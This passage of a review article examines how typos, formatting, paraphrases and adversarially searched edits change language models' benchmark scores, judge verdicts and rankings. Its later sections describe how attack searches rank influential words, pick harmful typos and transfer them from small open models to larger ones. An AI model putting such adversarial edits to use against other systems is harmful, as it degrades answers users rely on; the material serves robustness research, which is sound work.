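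But the paper's check by human markers limits its conclusion. Three students marked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark in all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the answer was right in some templates and wrong in others (14% on ARC-Challenge and 48% on GPQA Diamond). Hua and colleagues read this as minimal variation, but a rigid marking rule can't explain it, because people marked the answers. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's average hardly moved while about one question in seven changed between right and wrong, so the changes must have largely cancelled out, as with Edit A in the grid. The paper has no repeated runs to show how many of these changes would have happened without a change of template.

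The criticism therefore applies most strongly to claims that a template changes a model's average accuracy or ranking when answers are marked by a fixed rule. It applies much less to claims about individual questions. It also may not extend to edits within the question itself, since none of the 12 templates added a typo or an irrelevant remark there.

Romanou and colleagues edited the questions, and they avoided the probability rule by telling models to reason freely and then put the chosen letter in a tag. Their program read only the tag, so a reply without one presumably counted as wrong. In one condition, with worked examples in the prompt and quotation marks as padding, Llama-3.1-8B scored 10.7%. This is worse than guessing, so the program probably found no readable answer in many of the replies. Rigid marking may explain part of that result too, but it is a less likely explanation for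 small losses in models that follow the format reliably.

The objection applies less to tests that run generated code, because a program that crashes has also failed its user. Whether an unreadable answer is a failure depends on who or what receives it. A person can tell that "I'd go with wind" means option C, but software that accepts only a single letter can't use that answer.

### Judge models react to wording too

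A judge model also needs a prompt, and its verdict may depend on the prompt's wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested this on 880 items that people had already labelled. The judge models decided whether a statement was true, which of two passages was more relevant to a query, and which of two responses was better, and they rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5.

Bellibatlu and colleagues showed each judge every item four times, twice with each of two instructions that asked for the same thing, such as whether a statement was "factually correct" or "accurate". They took the share of verdicts that agreed across the two wordings and subtracted the share that agreed when the wording was identical. A negative result means that rewording the instruction changes verdicts more often than repeating it does.

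| Task | Possible verdicts | Average change in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | −18.1 points |
| Truth of a statement | Yes or no | −5.7 points |
| Better response | A or B | −4.5 points |
| More relevant passage | A or B | −3.4 points |

A five-point scale offers more ways to disagree. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the coherence ratings to high or low, the loss shrank to 7.4 points. They also corrected for the tendency of models from the same company to behave alike, since seven such models are not seven independent pieces of evidence. After that correction, only the losses in coherence and truth were clearly larger than two points, which they had set as the smallest loss that mattered. The sample contains no OpenAI models.

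The subtraction can mislead when a judge is very noisy. A judge that picks between two answers at random agrees with itself half the time whether or not the wording changes, so the difference is zero, which looks like perfect stability. Something similar happened when Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 inside an agent program instead of calling it directly. On coherence, its agreement across wordings fell from 79% to 56%, but its agreement on identical prompts fell even further, from almost 100% to 68%. The apparent effect of rewording therefore shrank from 20.6 points to 12.4, although the judge had become less reliable. Bellibatlu and colleagues draw no conclusions from cases where agreement on identical prompts is below 90%. Anyone who uses repeated runs as a control needs a similar rule.

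Yagubyan found that switching to an equivalent judging prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, with 20 votes per prompt in each case. At the default temperature of 1, 13.6% of individual votes went against the majority, and it took 11 votes to match the majority verdict from 50 votes with 95% reliability. These numbers come from only two models, and Yagubyan chose pairs of answers close in quality, which makes disagreement more likely.

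None of this overturns the result of Hua and colleagues, because their judge had the easier task of checking whether each reply matched a correct answer it was given. Its agreement with the human majority was 0.92 overall, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only 0.67 on NarrativeQA's free-text answers. Judges are less reliable when they rate an essay or a piece of advice without a reference answer. If such ratings drop after a prompt edit, the cause could be the model under test or the judge. To separate the two, a tester can have the judge grade the same replies several times under more than one instruction.

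### Checking that the meaning survived

A drop in score counts as damage only if the edited prompt still has the same correct answer. Researchers check this with automatic similarity scores, judge models or human readers, but each method misses something.

Similarity scores take little computation. A program turns two texts into lists of numbers and measures how closely the lists point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum. Romanou and colleagues found an average score of 0.962 for edits other than paraphrases. But a high score doesn't guarantee the same answer, since changing one digit or adding "not" may barely affect the score and still reverse what is true.

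Three people rated how well each paraphrase kept the original meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5. About 5% of the paraphrases were deliberately bad, to check that the raters would use the low end of the scale. About 98% of the ratings for the real paraphrases were 4 or 5.

Their check on typos and damaged words may have missed many spoiled questions. The judge model flagged only five of 2,400 cases, but it disagreed with the human experts on 6% of the smaller sample. If it flagged edits as rarely in that sample, then most of the disagreements must be edits that an expert considered harmful and the judge did not flag. The true rate of spoiled questions could then be nearer one in 20 than one in 500, which would matter because typical losses from typos are only a few points.

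Mistakes in the instructions are also easy to overlook. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark in which one template had reversed the meaning of the answers, so that a judge that answered correctly both times appeared to contradict itself. They now check automatically that paired instructions allow the same answers and never reverse the question. They have not had anyone independently confirm that the paired instructions call for the same judgement, but they publish all the templates, and there are only 40 pairs, so readers can check for themselves.

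### Scoring without a known answer

Accuracy can't be measured when nobody knows the correct answer yet. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) instead ask related questions whose answers must be consistent with each other. If two answers conflict, at least one is wrong, even if no one can say which.

They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on forecasts of future events. For paraphrases *A*<sub>1</sub>, *A*<sub>2</sub> and so on of the same question, the violation is the largest gap between any two of the model's probabilities:

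$$\max_{i,j}\left|\Pr(A_i) - \Pr(A_j)\right|$$

If a model gives 30%, 45% and 55% for three wordings, the violation is 0.25, and at least one forecast must be off by 12.5 points or more. Another check asks for the probability that an event happens and the probability that it doesn't, which should add up to 1. The violation is the amount by which they fail to:

$$\left|\Pr(A) - \big(1 - \Pr(\text{not } A)\big)\right|$$

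A third check uses quantities that can move in only one direction, such as the number of people who have ever climbed Everest. The violation is (1 − *ρ*)/2, where *ρ* is the rank correlation between the forecasts and the correct order. It is 0 when the order is right and 1 when it is completely reversed. The last check uses Bayes' rule, which requires that *P*(*A* | *B*)*P*(*B*) = *P*(*B* | *A*)*P*(*A*). Its violation is the square root of the difference between the two sides.

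| Check | GPT-3.5: violations above 0.2 | GPT-4: violations above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Event and its opposite | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| One-way quantities | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Both models are now old, so the method matters more than the percentages. Fluri and colleagues took the median of several runs to reduce noise. They also asked the models the identical question four times, and found that randomness explained less than 20% of the large violations in the paraphrase test. Because the answers are probabilities, the test also shows sensitivity to wording without comparing replies to a reference answer.

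A targeted search can find failures that random paraphrasing rarely causes. Fluri and colleagues tested a legal classifier on human-rights cases. It rarely changed its decision when they paraphrased a randomly chosen fact, but half of its "no violation" decisions flipped when they paraphrased the fact to which it gave most weight. Finding that fact required white-box access to the classifier.

Passing one check is weak evidence that a model will pass the others. When a prompt told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, large violations of the check on opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but large violations of the paraphrase check rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. A model that answers 50% to every question satisfies the paraphrase check, the check on opposites and Bayes' rule, even though its forecasts contain no information.

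## How much do ordinary typos, formatting and rewording cost?

To measure how edits affect scores when they are not chosen to do damage, researchers usually apply a fixed rule to every question in a benchmark and compare the scores before and after. Typos mostly lower scores by two to nine percentage points, depending on the model and how many words contain them. Results for formatting and rewording vary far more, partly because researchers have edited different parts of the prompt and graded the answers in different ways.

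### An early warning about formatting

In an early, often-cited study, *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of prompts. For example, they put a different separator after "Answer", wrote a label in capitals, or enclosed option letters in square brackets instead of round ones. For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they drew ten formats at random and measured the gap between the best and worst accuracy. The median gap was 7.5 points, and the largest, on LLaMA-2-13B, was 76.

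These figures compare the best-scoring format with the worst-scoring one, so a developer who picks a format at random should expect to lose only part of the gap. The marking may also have inflated the gaps, because the main score used the kind of probability rule that Hua and colleagues later criticised. Sclar and colleagues found even larger gaps when they checked whether the reply began with the expected answer, but that rule is rigid too. All the models they tested are now old.

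Their finding about model comparisons has held up better. A format that worked well for one model often didn't work well for another. When one of LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other won by at least two points in a different format. In about three-quarters of those reversals, both leads were statistically significant.

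### Fifteen edits on eight models

Romanou and colleagues tested newer models on a wider range of edits. Their main results come from six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), ARC and GPQA (science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA and LogiQA. They also tested two of the models on programming tasks and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The 15 edits fall into four groups:

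- **Word-level edits** add typos, delete small words such as "of", insert runs of spaces, put spaces around punctuation, or merge or split words.
- **Padding** puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks before and after the text.
- **Additions** give the model a persona, make an emotional plea, or add an explanatory paraphrase.
- **Paraphrases**, which GPT-4o wrote, change the vocabulary, the sentence structure, or anything that leaves the meaning alone.

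The check in which 99.8% of the judged cases kept the necessary information covered four of the six word-level edits.

The table gives the loss in percentage points from the most harmful edit in each group, averaged over the six benchmarks. The prompts contained no worked examples.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Additions | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
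| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | None |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | None |

"None" means that all three kinds of paraphrase raised the score, by about two or three points.

Because each figure describes the worst edit in its group, it overstates the cost of a typical one. For word-level edits, the averages are much lower:

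| Model | Typos | Small words deleted | Runs of spaces | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 6.5 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 9.3 | 8.3 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.3 | 6.2 | 9.4 | 5.8 |

Claude's 6.5-point loss came from runs of spaces. This edit has a 10% chance of adding one to ten spaces after each character, which splits many words, and few people type like that by accident. The typo figures are also high for ordinary use, since the setting gives every word a 50% chance of a typo. Tran measured smaller average losses on ARC's harder questions, of 2.3 points for realistic typos, 1.9 for repeated letters and 0.3 for extra spaces.

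GPT-5 appears to be the more fragile of the two commercial models, but the evidence is weak. When Romanou and colleagues allowed for the small number of benchmarks, the likely range for its worst word-level loss was 4 to 17 points, compared with 4 to 10 for Claude. GPT-5 also lost between 3.5 and 5.7 points on ten of the twelve non-padding edits. One of these was adding spaces around punctuation, which lowered no other model's score by more than 1.1 points. Losses this uniform could come from a difference between batches of runs instead of the edits, and the researchers ran each prompt only once. GPT-5 scored 74.0% on the original questions, below the 75.7% of the much smaller Qwen3-4B, so minimal thinking probably kept it from performing at its best.

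The paper's headline figure, a loss of up to about 21%, comes from a single combination of model and edit. Llama 3.1 8B scored 43.5% on the original questions and 21.9% when quotation marks surrounded the text, a drop of 21.6 percentage points, or about half of its original score. The lower score is worse than guessing, so unreadable replies probably explain part of the loss. With the same edit, Claude lost 1.9 points and GPT-5 lost 0.8.

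Worked examples in the prompt did not reliably reduce the drop in scores. Typos lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 18.3 points with examples and 7.5 without them, and quotation marks lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 27.3 points with examples and 16.5 without them.

The results on school mathematics are harder to interpret. Qwen3-32B solved 65% of the original GSM8K problems but only 20% with padding. Llama 3.3 70B lost less than 5 points from padding and gained almost 12 from additions such as a persona or an emotional plea. Such additions are unlikely to make a model that much better at arithmetic, so they may have changed how it laid out its answers. On the programming tasks, word-level edits cut both models' scores to below 2%, largely because the models copied the damaged words into their code.

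### What happens to rankings

An edit that hurts some models more than others can change their order on a leaderboard. Romanou and colleagues ranked the six open models on each benchmark before and after each edit, and the order changed in 63% of cases.

This includes changes as small as two adjacent models swapping places. The researchers also measured how well the rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means an identical order. With six models, one such swap lowers agreement to 0.94. Without worked examples, agreement averaged 0.91 after they added spaces around punctuation, a smaller change than two swaps would cause. It fell to 0.63 after they put line breaks around the text, about the same as the top model dropping to fourth place.

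The test has no repeated runs of the original questions for comparison. Two models that score within a point of each other could swap places by chance, so some of the 63% would presumably occur even without edits. The larger changes from line breaks and quotation marks are more convincing.

### When edits accumulate

Romanou and colleagues also increased the number of edits in each prompt for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B. Accuracy fell mostly steadily as they added typos. Extra spaces and line breaks around the text made little difference, however many there were, but adding more quotation marks did more damage.

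*LANTERN* (2026), which covers small, older models, reports a similar steady decline from typos on MMLU. On the harder MMLU-Pro, accuracy barely changed, and the small model Gemma-2-2B stayed close to its original score even at a 50% typo rate. A weak model gets few of the harder questions right even without typos, so its accuracy has little room to fall, and the result doesn't show that hard questions protect a model.

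Real prompts often contain several kinds of mistake at once. Romanou and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions altered by pairs of edits, and the worst pairs lowered accuracy by up to about 45 points. The order of the edits also mattered. For example, adding typos and then splitting words produces different text from splitting the words first. The two edits in a pair rarely cancelled each other out. These results come from one model that is unusually sensitive to padding, so other models may lose less accuracy.

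### Workplace tasks with longer answers

In most of these tests, the model answers with a single letter. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications* (Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues, 2026) tested tasks closer to office work. The researchers, from the business software company ServiceNow, used GPT-4.1 to generate material about 420 computing problems, such as a security update that locks people out of their laptops. Eleven models then summarised support cases and chats, answered questions from documents, and extracted details to fill in a form.

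A judge model first decided whether the reply to the edited prompt differed in content from the reply to the original. If it did, the researchers compared the quality of the two replies. Suppose that 50 of 100 replies differ in content and 15 of those also differ in quality. The robustness score is then

$$1 - (0.50 \times 0.30) = 0.85$$

or 85%. Bogavelli and colleagues also sent each model the identical prompt twice, which gave an average score of 94.3%. Quality therefore changed in 5.7% of cases without any edit at all. With changes to spelling, punctuation, spacing, capitals, wording or tone, it changed in 14.5%. About nine points of instability are left once the normal variation is subtracted.

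The score counts an answer that got better the same way as one that got worse. Those nine points therefore show that harmless edits change the quality of longer answers more often than chance does, but they don't measure how much worse the answers become on average.

The abstract's claim that minor edits reduce performance by "up to 40 percentage points" also needs care, because the figure seems to come from an edit that changes the request. Llama 3.1 8B's average score fell by 39.4 points when the researchers translated the material into one language and asked for the reply in another. Asking for a different output format also changes the request, and some individual formats caused even larger falls. Mistral Small 3.2 scored 35.0% when the prompt asked for XML, a structured file format, compared with 96.6% on identical prompts. Among edits that don't change the request, moving parts of the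 prompt did more harm than misspelling them. Moving the instructions or the case details lowered scores by an average of 18 points from the identical-prompt level, although two of the models' scores varied enormously between runs.

### Why results on rewording disagree

The paraphrases that Romanou and colleagues tested lowered most models' scores by less than a point. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, found a much larger effect. They tested 23 models on prompts that a language model had reworded, either by replacing words with synonyms or by keeping the words but rearranging the sentences, for instance from active to passive. On MMLU, synonyms lowered scores by an average of 7.7 points and rearrangement by only 1.6.

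Two models appear in both studies, so a difference in models cannot explain the gap:

| Model | Vocabulary changed: Romanou and colleagues | Vocabulary changed: Kostić and colleagues | Structure changed: Romanou and colleagues | Structure changed: Kostić and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.8 lost | 9.3 lost | 0.9 lost | 1.6 lost |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.7 gained | 8.1 lost | 1.8 gained | 2.3 lost |

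The figures from Romanou and colleagues are averages over six benchmarks, while those from Kostić and colleagues are for MMLU alone, which may account for a few points of the difference. The figures differ most for vocabulary changes, and an example from Kostić and colleagues suggests why. In a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct answer is "Hierarchy of needs", the name of his theory. The edited version changed this option to "Ladder of necessities" and another option, "Goal-setting", to "Objective-establishing".

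The rewriting model had been instructed to preserve technical terms, but here it did not. A student who knows Maslow's theory could probably still work out the answer, but the question is harder because the name was part of what it tested. If many items changed in this way, some of the 7.7 points come from edits that do not fully preserve the meaning. The results on SQuAD, a reading test in which the answer is a phrase from a passage, fit this explanation. There the researchers kept the answer phrase unchanged, and synonyms lowered the scores of 21 of the 23 models by between 2.9 and 5.8 points.

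A free paraphrase may also make a question easier. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's paraphrases standardise the language, or that models do better on model-written text. The second idea can't fully explain the effect, since a language model also wrote the synonyms that hurt performance.

The same kind of rewording can also help one model and hurt another. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) covers 26 kinds of linguistic change across 120 tasks. On summarisation, changing the forms of words in the prompt improved the performance of the larger model Command R+ by 23.6%, but reduced that of Llama 3 8B by 16.4% and Gemma 7B by 16.1%. The average effect across models can therefore be close to zero even when individual models gain or lose a lot.

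### The instruction is more sensitive than the role

An edit's effect depends on which part of the prompt it changes. *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?* compares five parts: the role ("You are a medical expert"), the directive that states the task, additional information, the output format and the examples. The researchers edited one part at a time and tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, on four sets of tasks: medical questions, translation, password strength and programming.

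They report "attack success rates", which measure how often the model's output was wrong or poor after the edit. These rates greatly overstate the harm from the edits, because they were also high in the control condition, where the researchers left the meaningful parts of the prompt alone. With symbols such as "@" and "#" in the directive, GPT-4o's rate averaged 60% over the four sets of tasks, compared with 52% in the control. Symbols in the role gave a rate of 51%. With synonyms, the rate was about four points above the control for the directive and three points below it for the role.

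These comparisons leave out a second set of results, which covers only the 20% of edited prompts that a language model scored as most surprising relative to the originals. Selecting the strangest edits tends to produce higher rates. GPT-4o's rate was 84% when the whole directive was deleted, but that edit removes the task itself.

### Do larger models cope better?

On MMLU, the larger models that Kostić and colleagues tested often lost more points than smaller ones when words were replaced with synonyms. The largest Gemma 3 model lost 9.5 points, while the smallest lost none. But the smallest model scored only 13% with the original wording, which is worse than guessing, so its score didn't reflect any real knowledge that synonyms could disrupt.

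Dividing a model's loss by its lead over guessing gives a fairer comparison. For example, Gemma 3 27B scored 76.5%, 51.5 points above the 25% expected from guessing, so its 9.5-point loss is 18% of that lead.

| Model | Original score | Points lost to synonyms | Share of lead over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 38.8% | 2.7 | 20% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.2% | 5.7 | 18% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.2% | 8.7 | 19% |
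| Gemma 3 27B | 76.5% | 9.5 | 18% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.0% | 7.0 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 8.1 | 21% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.4% | 9.3 | 17% |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.0% | 9.7 | 24% |
| Qwen3 30B | 77.2% | 8.4 | 16% |
| Qwen3 235B | 85.5% | 9.4 | 16% |

On this measure, size makes little difference among the Gemma models and helps somewhat among the others. Romanou and colleagues also found a modest benefit from size in their typo tests, with losses of 9.3 points for Qwen3-4B, 8.5 for Qwen3-8B and 7.5 for Qwen3-32B. *LANTERN* likewise describes larger versions of a model as only slightly more robust. With padding, however, the 8B Qwen model lost more than twice as much as the 4B one.

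A model's training seems to affect its robustness more than its size does. In the workplace tests by Bogavelli and colleagues, larger models in the same family were more stable, but the best and worst of the small open models both had 8 billion parameters. Ministral 3 8B had an overall robustness score of 89.4%, and Llama 3.1 8B had 69.5%. Ministral also scored slightly higher than GPT-OSS 120B, which had 87.3%, though that gap is smaller than GPT-OSS's own variation between runs. Llama 3.1 8B is also the most fragile model in the first table above, so a comparison that uses it as the only small model will make size look more important than it is.

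### Does reasoning help?

A model might recover from a typo if it writes out its reasoning before answering. Romanou and colleagues tested this by asking Claude Opus 4.5 for this kind of reasoning, called chain-of-thought. They used three word-level edits: typos, deleted small words and runs of spaces.

| | Original questions | Edited questions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without chain of thought** | 92.00% | 89.21% | 2.79 points |
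| **With chain of thought** | 93.02% | 90.64% | 2.38 points |

Reasoning made Claude more accurate overall but did little to protect it from the edits. The edits raised the error rate from 8.00% to 10.79% without chain of thought, and from 6.98% to 9.36% with it. The increase was 0.41 points smaller with reasoning, but in both cases the number of errors grew by about a third.

The 2.79-point drop is also much smaller than the 4.3 to 6.5 points Claude lost to the same three edits in the main results. For this analysis, the researchers left out questions where their program could not extract an answer and pooled the rest, so large benchmarks counted for more. If the exclusions explain much of the difference, some of the loss in the main results came from replies the program could not read rather than from wrong answers.

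Romanou and colleagues propose that reasoning helps only when the edit does not damage the reasoning itself. A judge model rated Claude's reasoning two to three points lower out of 100 on edited questions, and higher ratings went with correct answers. The judge was told to ignore whether Claude's answer was right, but it could see the correct answer and may have been influenced by it. The link between higher ratings and correct answers is therefore weak support for the theory.

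A model's built-in reasoning mode differs from a prompt that asks for written working, and it can work on a question for far longer. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal thinking, and Bogavelli and colleagues ran every reasoning model at its lowest setting. There appear to be no published measurements of how much full reasoning reduces the harm from unselected edits, and none for models released since mid-2026. The newest model with a dated version in these studies is GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

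## How much worse is it when someone searches for the most harmful edit?

In *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested Mistral-7B, a small open model, on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. Four random typos in each question lowered its score by 4.5 percentage points. Four typos that a program picked for the harm they do lowered it by 16.6 points, so the search accounts for about 12 points of the drop. This kind of search tailors the edit to each prompt, unlike attacks that reuse one phrase on many prompts.

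### How a search finds a harmful edit

Most searches work like TextFooler's attack on film reviews. They rank the words by their influence, try small changes to the most influential ones, and keep the most harmful changes. They repeat this until the answer is wrong or the number of edits reaches a fixed limit, called the edit budget.

A program that searches for the most harmful edit needs a score that shows whether each edit brings the model closer to a mistake. Checking whether the answer is right or wrong is usually too coarse, because most single edits don't change the result. Searches therefore tend to use probabilities, such as how likely the model is to give the correct answer.

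With white-box access, the program can calculate a gradient, as in the attack on images, and estimate every word's influence at once. With black-box access, it has to delete or change the words one at a time and send each version to the model. For a 25-word question, ranking the words would take 25 queries, and testing 40 candidates for each of four edits would take another 160. If the model returns only text, the program can measure how much the reply differs from the original, but a different reply is not necessarily worse.

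### PromptRobust and the shared instruction

*PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), first called PromptBench, was an early benchmark of this kind. It adapted seven existing attack methods and tested them on 13 datasets covering eight tasks, including sentiment analysis, exam questions, translation and mathematics. The attacks edited the instruction, such as "calculate the answer to the following problem", and left the questions alone. All the questions in a dataset share the instruction, so each attack searched for a single edit that would lower the total score. Finding one took about 100 passes through the dataset on average.

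The table gives the average relative drop for each method. Three of the four levels have one figure for each of two methods.

| Level | Edits to the instruction | Average relative drop |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | Typos, such as "answex" for "answer" | 17% and 21% |
| Words | Synonyms, or other words that fit the context | 31% and 33% |
| Sentences | Useless additions, such as "and true is true" or a random string | 11% and 12% |
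| Meaning | Instructions written in six other languages, then translated into English | 22% |

The paper's introduction gives 39% for word-level attacks, which does not match its results.

Some word-level edits did damage by changing the prompt's meaning. TextFooler, for example, changed "calculate the answer" to "calculate the address". Five volunteers judged at least 85% of a sample of edited prompts acceptable, but they accepted one that asked the model to resolve a mathematical "answer" instead of a "question". The averages in the table also include the kinds of prompt that the volunteers rejected, although Zhu and colleagues report that excluding unacceptable prompts did not change their conclusions.

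Two weak models also raise the average drops. Vicuna-13B's scores fell by 69% and Llama-2-13B's by 51%, while the other four models' fell by 8% to 18%. With unedited instructions, Vicuna averaged 21% on a sentiment test with two possible answers, where guessing would score about 50%. Many of its replies were probably unusable even before the edits, so its relative drop means little.

The way the starting prompts were chosen also makes the drops look larger. Zhu and colleagues wrote ten prompts of each type and attacked the three that scored best. Part of a top score is usually luck, so even a harmless change to those prompts would tend to lower it. Zhu and colleagues compared the edited prompts with the originals but not with random edits of the same size, so their averages do not show how much of the loss came from searching for harmful edits.

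GPT-4's relative drop was only 8%, but Zhu and colleagues tested it with the prompts that had worked best against ChatGPT, because a direct search on GPT-4 would have cost too much. Edits generally did much less harm to other models than to the one they were made for. For example, prompts edited to mislead ChatGPT lowered the scores of Google's UL2 by at most 8%.

### Typos chosen for the harm they do

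Gan and colleagues searched for typos in the questions themselves. Their program does not look for a particular wrong answer. Instead, it raises the probability that the model will reply "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question." If *Q* is the edited question and *T* is that reply, the program tries to make this loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(T \mid Q) = -\log p(T \mid Q)$$

In each round, the program uses the gradient to find the most influential words. It then makes a batch of candidates, each with one random typo in one of those words. The typo can be a letter swapped for one on a neighbouring key, a doubled letter, a missing letter or an extra space. The program keeps the candidate with the lowest loss and starts the next round from it.

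An attacker who uses this method doesn't need to know the correct answer. Although the search looks for edits that make the model apologize, the failures shown in the paper are mistakes in reasoning. In a problem about how many novels someone wrote, the typos "yar" for "year" and "haas" for "has" led the model to reverse the relationship between this year's number and last year's. A search that measured wrong answers directly might do more damage.

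The next table shows accuracy on GSM8K. The program searched for harmful edits directly on the first three models. The other four received questions it had edited to mislead Mistral-7B.

| Model | Source of the edits | Original | 1 edit | 2 edits | 4 edits | 8 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Own search | 43.7% | 38.6% | 35.4% | 27.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma-7B | Own search | 39.9% | 38.7% | 36.8% | 29.8% | 23.1% |
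| Llama-2-7B | Own search | 27.3% | 21.8% | 19.7% | 14.7% | 10.6% |
| Vicuna-33B | Mistral-7B | 38.2% | 35.3% | 32.6% | 26.4% | 22.5% |
| Mixtral-8×7B | Mistral-7B | 68.5% | 66.7% | 62.8% | 57.9% | 53.4% |
| ChatGPT | Mistral-7B | 72% | 68% | 66% | 62% | 58% |
| GPT-4 | Mistral-7B | 88% | 87% | 86% | 84% | 81% |

Eight typos cost Mistral-7B more than half of its original score. For three of the models, Gan and colleagues also tried four random typos, drawn from the same kinds of slip but placed in any word:

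| Model | Points lost to four random typos | Points lost to four searched typos |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.5 | 16.6 |
| Gemma-7B | None (0.4 gained) | 10.1 |
| Vicuna-33B | 0.8 | 11.8 |

The search therefore added 10 to 12 points to the loss on GSM8K. The results were similar on MMLU's exam questions and on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Across all three benchmarks, random typos lowered the models' scores by 0.3 to 2.6 points on average, while typos found by search lowered them by 8 to 12.

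Part of this difference may arise because the search edits more important words. About 80% of the words it edited were nouns, verbs or adjectives. In one example, it changed "much" to "muxh" in a question about a price increase. Random typos often land in words such as "the", which a reader could do without. A better control would put random typos in the same important words, which would show how much harm comes from the exact misspelling.

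It would also help explain why the typos work on other models, since the words that matter in a mathematics problem are much the same for all of them. Vicuna-33B lost 11.8 points to typos the program chose for their effect on Mistral-7B, although random typos hardly affected it. This is good evidence that an attacker can search on a small open model and use the result on a larger one. There is no random-typo control for Mixtral, ChatGPT or GPT-4, so some of their losses may come from typos in general rather than from the search.

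With eight edits, GPT-4's error rate on GSM8K rose from 12% to 19%, an increase of more than half, though Gan and colleagues conclude that typos have a negligible effect on the model. They tested only 100 questions, so the increase could be partly chance.

There is less evidence that the edits preserved the meaning. Gan and colleagues argue that readers would hardly notice the edits because the edited and original prompts overlap closely. But two prompts can overlap closely even when an edit has damaged an essential word. For example, in a question about what an objective should not be, one edit changed the answer option "Time-bound" to "Tie-bound".

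Where the typos go also matters. A character-level method from *PromptRobust* that confines typos to the instruction lowered the average scores of Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Vicuna-33B by only about 0.1 points. The drop may be small because a model can often infer the task from the question and its answer options.

All of these models are now old. Romanou and colleagues tested newer ones, but only with typos that weren't selected for harm, so their results don't show how much more damage a search would do on a current model.

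### The worst of eleven wordings

A search can also choose from a fixed list of candidates instead of building an edit step by step. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each request in a small, varied set of user requests. People then checked and corrected the paraphrases, so these probably preserve the original meaning better than edits from automatic searches do.

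Seven models answered all eleven versions of each request. GPT-4 Turbo then compared every reply with one of its own and estimated the chance that the model's reply was better. A score of 50 means the two replies are equally good.

| Model | Average wording | Worst wording | Best wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 19.5 | 5.4 | 43.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | 24.0 | 4.8 | 52.1 |
| Llama-2-70B | 29.2 | 9.4 | 54.9 |
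| Mistral-7B | 21.8 | 4.2 | 45.3 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 31.0 | 8.7 | 62.4 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 20.0 | 5.4 | 39.9 |

The seventh model, Gemma-1.1-2B, had a similar spread. Llama-2-70B could seem either slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo or far worse, depending on the wording. The larger Llama models had higher average scores, but the gap between their best and worst wordings was no smaller.

The average column shows what a randomly chosen wording would score, so picking the worst of eleven cost Llama-2-70B another 19.8 points. Most of that loss took only a few attempts. Cao and colleagues calculated the model's average score for every possible selection of wordings:

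| Number of wordings tried | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with the worst of them | 29.2 | 21.0 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 11.2 | 9.4 |
| Score with the best of them | 29.2 | 37.3 | 42.0 | 47.6 | 52.2 | 54.9 |

Some of this gap is chance, since replies and judge ratings can vary even when the prompt stays the same. The main results do not include repeated runs of the original request, so they can't show how much of the 19.8 points comes from the wording.

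The worst wording of a request usually differed between models, which limits how much effort an attacker could save by reusing one wording. The three Llama models shared the same worst wording in only 2% of requests, and the two Gemma models in 13%. These rates are only a little above the 0.8% and 9% expected by chance.

Cao and colleagues also compared how the models ranked all eleven wordings, using a measure called Kendall's *W*. It was 0.44 for the Llama models, 0.55 for the Gemma models and 0.24 for all seven. These values make the agreement look stronger than it is, because *W* depends on the number of models. Two models that rank wordings at random would average 0.5. For *m* models, the average correlation between the rankings of any two is

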